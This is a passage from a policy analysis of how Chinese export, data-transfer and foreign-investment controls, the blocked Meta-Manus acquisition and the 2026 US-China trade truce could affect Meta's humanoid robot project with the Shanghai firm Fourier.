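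Two of the measures could affect a project like Max if Beijing extended them. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that nobody in China may trade or cooperate with Compliance Testing. If Beijing applied the same ban to Meta, Fourier would have to stop working with it. There is no sign that Beijing is considering this.

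China's printer investigation covers driver and embedded software that foreigners develop, test or maintain. The FCC's test for robots depends on where the hardware comes from and leaves out the origin of the software. The Chinese investigation doesn't cover robots, but if Beijing applied the same approach to them, a Fourier-built humanoid running Meta's software could face a security investigation in China.

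### The response to the Meta report

Chinese state media treated the report of 31 October as good news. Liu and Tao used it to argue that the two countries' robot industries complement each other and that decoupling is unrealistic. On 3 November, People's Daily published a Spanish translation of their article, *Asociación entre Meta y Fourier destaca la complementariedad en robótica* (2026). The translation reaches more readers, but it relies on the same expert, Chen Jing, and adds no new evidence of what Beijing thinks.

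Chinese business coverage was more factual. Eastmoney's *Meta与中国企业合作开发人形机器人* (2026), which carries Yicai's report, gives the project's main details and notes that Fourier declined to comment.

An English-language news search found no comment on the Meta report from China's foreign or commerce ministry. The search would have missed any official remark or criticism of the project published only in Chinese. Chinese critics could point out that Fourier may be helping a wealthy American company learn to build humanoids that compete with Chinese ones.

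The state media response is therefore weak evidence that Beijing approves of the partnership, and it does not settle how much technology Fourier may share.

### Which Chinese controls could apply

| Control | What it covers | Who decides | Does it plausibly reach Max? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export catalogue | Know-how, designs and software on a government list | Commerce and science ministries write the list; provincial commerce departments issue licences | Yes, if Fourier gives Meta listed technology |
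| Magnet licensing | Certain rare earths and magnets that contain them | Commerce ministry | Hardly, while the robots are built in Shanghai; much more if production moves |
| Data export rules | Personal data and "important data" leaving China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, but a small test would face lighter requirements |
| Foreign investment security review | Investments that affect national security | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the commerce ministry | Probably not, unless Meta gains ownership or control |

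China's technology export rules are the control most likely to affect a development contract. They cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so they apply even if Meta doesn't buy any part of Fourier. Fourier would need a licence to export anything on the restricted list and could not export anything on the prohibited list.

TechNode (2026) reports that core AI algorithms count as restricted technology. In 2020 the two ministries also added voice recognition and related ways of interacting with AI to the catalogue. If Fourier wrote the software that lets Max respond to speech, it might need a licence to send the code to California. It is less clear whether the catalogue covers the joint designs and balance software that Fourier more probably contributed. That would depend on the exact technical description in each entry, and neither company has disclosed what Fourier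 handed over.

China's export licensing rules apply to technology leaving the country. If Meta's engineers brought their own code to Shanghai, Chinese licensing would not be the main issue, though US export rules could be. Code written jointly could raise questions under both countries' rules.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and some magnets that contain them. Two of the elements, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot, which is useful in a robot's joints. That month Elon Musk said China wanted assurances that magnets for Tesla's Optimus robot would not be used for military purposes.

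China's export licensing covers magnets more clearly than finished machines that contain them. Fourier can fit Chinese magnets into motors in Shanghai and export only the completed robot. An American actuator factory would have to import the magnets and might have to wait for a Chinese licence. The FCC ban gives Meta a reason to make actuators in the United States, but China's licensing makes that riskier.

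The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But US officials said in September 2026 that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

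**Data.** China's rules on sending data abroad are roughly a mirror image of the US Justice Department's rule. They would matter if Meta wanted recordings of people in Shanghai to train or test the robot. Under thresholds set in 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it exports:

- personal data on more than a million people in a year
- sensitive personal data, such as face recognition data, on more than 10,000 people in a year
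- any amount of "important data", which the authorities consider significant for national security or the economy

A test with 40 Fourier employees would be far below the first two thresholds. To export face data, the companies would usually still need to file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certification. Joint positions and motor temperatures are not personal data, so Meta could probably export them freely unless the authorities had classified them as important data.

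A larger home trial would raise data-sharing problems in either country. Meta could struggle to show American recordings to Fourier's engineers in Shanghai, and Fourier could need permission to send Chinese recordings to Meta's engineers in California. The companies might have to train or test the same robot on two separate sets of data.

China's security review of foreign investment covers new businesses, purchases of shares or assets, and investment "through other means". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes the process in detail. Investors must file before they gain control of a Chinese company in an important field, including key technologies. Control can mean the ability to influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even without a majority of the shares.

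A full review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in total, and the authorities can extend the last stage. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. An ordinary contract to develop a robot doesn't look like an investment, but the rules could apply if Meta bought a minority stake with a veto over Fourier's technology. The US Treasury would probably want a notice in that case too.

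### The Manus precedent

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. A Chinese team founded the company, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut its staff in China. Meta's attempt to buy it is the closest precedent for the Fourier project because both involve Meta and Beijing's concern about advanced technology going to an American company.

| Date | Event |
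|---|---|
| June 2025 | Manus moves to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta, in a deal worth over $2 billion |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry announces an assessment of the deal |
| March 2026 | Officials call the two founders to Beijing; Meta defends the deal as lawful |
| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |

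The timeline combines dates from Zhou, Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, the legal publisher Chambers, and Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters' unnamed sources for the claim that the founders could not leave China after the March meetings.

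The order was one sentence long, gave no reasons and, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), did not name Meta. The law firm O'Melveny infers the order's legal basis from the office that issued it, which runs the foreign investment security review at the NDRC. The order also called Manus a "project" rather than naming a legal entity, which O'Melveny sees as a sign that Beijing was focusing on the Chinese business behind the Singapore company.

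Trivium China, a research firm, says Beijing had never publicly used this mechanism before and chose it over antitrust law and export controls. TechNode suggests the parties also failed to follow the procedures for exporting technology and data. Those rules may have influenced the decision, but the order doesn't cite them.

The order required the companies to undo a deal they had already begun to carry out. Former Manus employees were working at Meta's Singapore site by April. Accounts from that spring do not establish whether Meta and Manus have since separated completely.

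Zhou suggests four concerns behind the decision. The table applies them to the Fourier project, as far as it is known.

| Concern about Manus | Does it apply to Fourier? |
|---|---|
| Chinese technology would go to an American owner | Partly; Meta may receive designs, but Fourier remains a separate company |
| Data and skilled staff would leave China | Less; Fourier's engineers are in Shanghai and the data are undisclosed |
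| The company had moved abroad, apparently to avoid Chinese rules | No; Fourier is still based in China |
| The deal would strengthen an American competitor in an important field | Yes, if Meta learns enough to build humanoids without Fourier |

For Beijing, a takeover is a much bigger loss than a development contract, because the buyer gets the company's staff, existing technology and everything it develops later. Under a development contract, Fourier keeps its staff and can earn money from Meta while working on its own robots. The contract could still transfer a lot of technology if it gave Meta the designs and an exclusive right to use them.

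Beijing undid the Manus deal through investment review, but it would more naturally restrict a contract by refusing a technology export licence. A refusal could block particular designs while letting the rest of the project continue. Officials might also simply tell Fourier to stop.

Work on Max probably began in late May or early June, four to six weeks after the Manus order. A contract would have been a sensible way for Meta to get Chinese expertise without another investment review. There is no evidence that Meta chose a contract for this reason, and the companies may have started negotiating before April.

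### The September summit and the trade truce

Both governments had reasons to avoid a dispute over robots in autumn 2026. A truce in late 2025 had paused their tariff war, and Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls this the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The ban in July and China's countermeasures in August came between that trip and Xi Jinping's return visit.

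The planned September meeting took place during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, none of which concerns robots. The leaders could have discussed the subject privately, but neither side appears to have announced any change to the ban.

The results on trade and technology were modest:

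- **The truce.** The two sides extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*.
- **Tariffs.** Each side agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Sputnik's *中国商务部解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), which reproduces the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation, says that about 90% of the products will return to the normal rates for trading partners.
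- **New boards.** A Board of Trade will work on tariffs and market access. A Board of Investment will discuss opportunities and obstacles, but within each country's existing laws.
- **AI.** The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The investment board could give companies a clearer idea of which deals Beijing will accept, but it can't overrule a security review. The incident channel might be useful if someone hacked many connected robots, though nothing published suggests that either government had robots in mind.

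Most accounts stress how much the summit left open. *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) describes personal diplomacy without major public breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the unresolved questions. China's commerce ministry was more positive, welcoming the trade truce extension as a source of stability (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026), written for businesses, calls the resulting clarity important but short-lived.

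Rare earths remain China's strongest bargaining tool. Trump softened his approach in 2025 after Beijing cut off supplies of critical minerals, according to AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Beijing could apply the same pressure in a dispute over robots, but doing so would also hurt Chinese companies that sell motors and magnets to American robot makers.

After a video call on 6 November, a week after the Meta report, both governments extended their suspensions of several trade measures. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists the Chinese measures as tariffs, port fees and restrictions on named American companies. The original truce also suspended the wider rare-earth controls that China announced in October 2025, so that suspension presumably lasts until 10 January too.

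If the truce then lapses, an American factory making actuators for a later Meta robot would be much more exposed than prototypes built in Shanghai. Xi and Trump had planned to attend the APEC summit in China and the G20 summit in the United States, which would give them two more chances to discuss an extension before the deadline.
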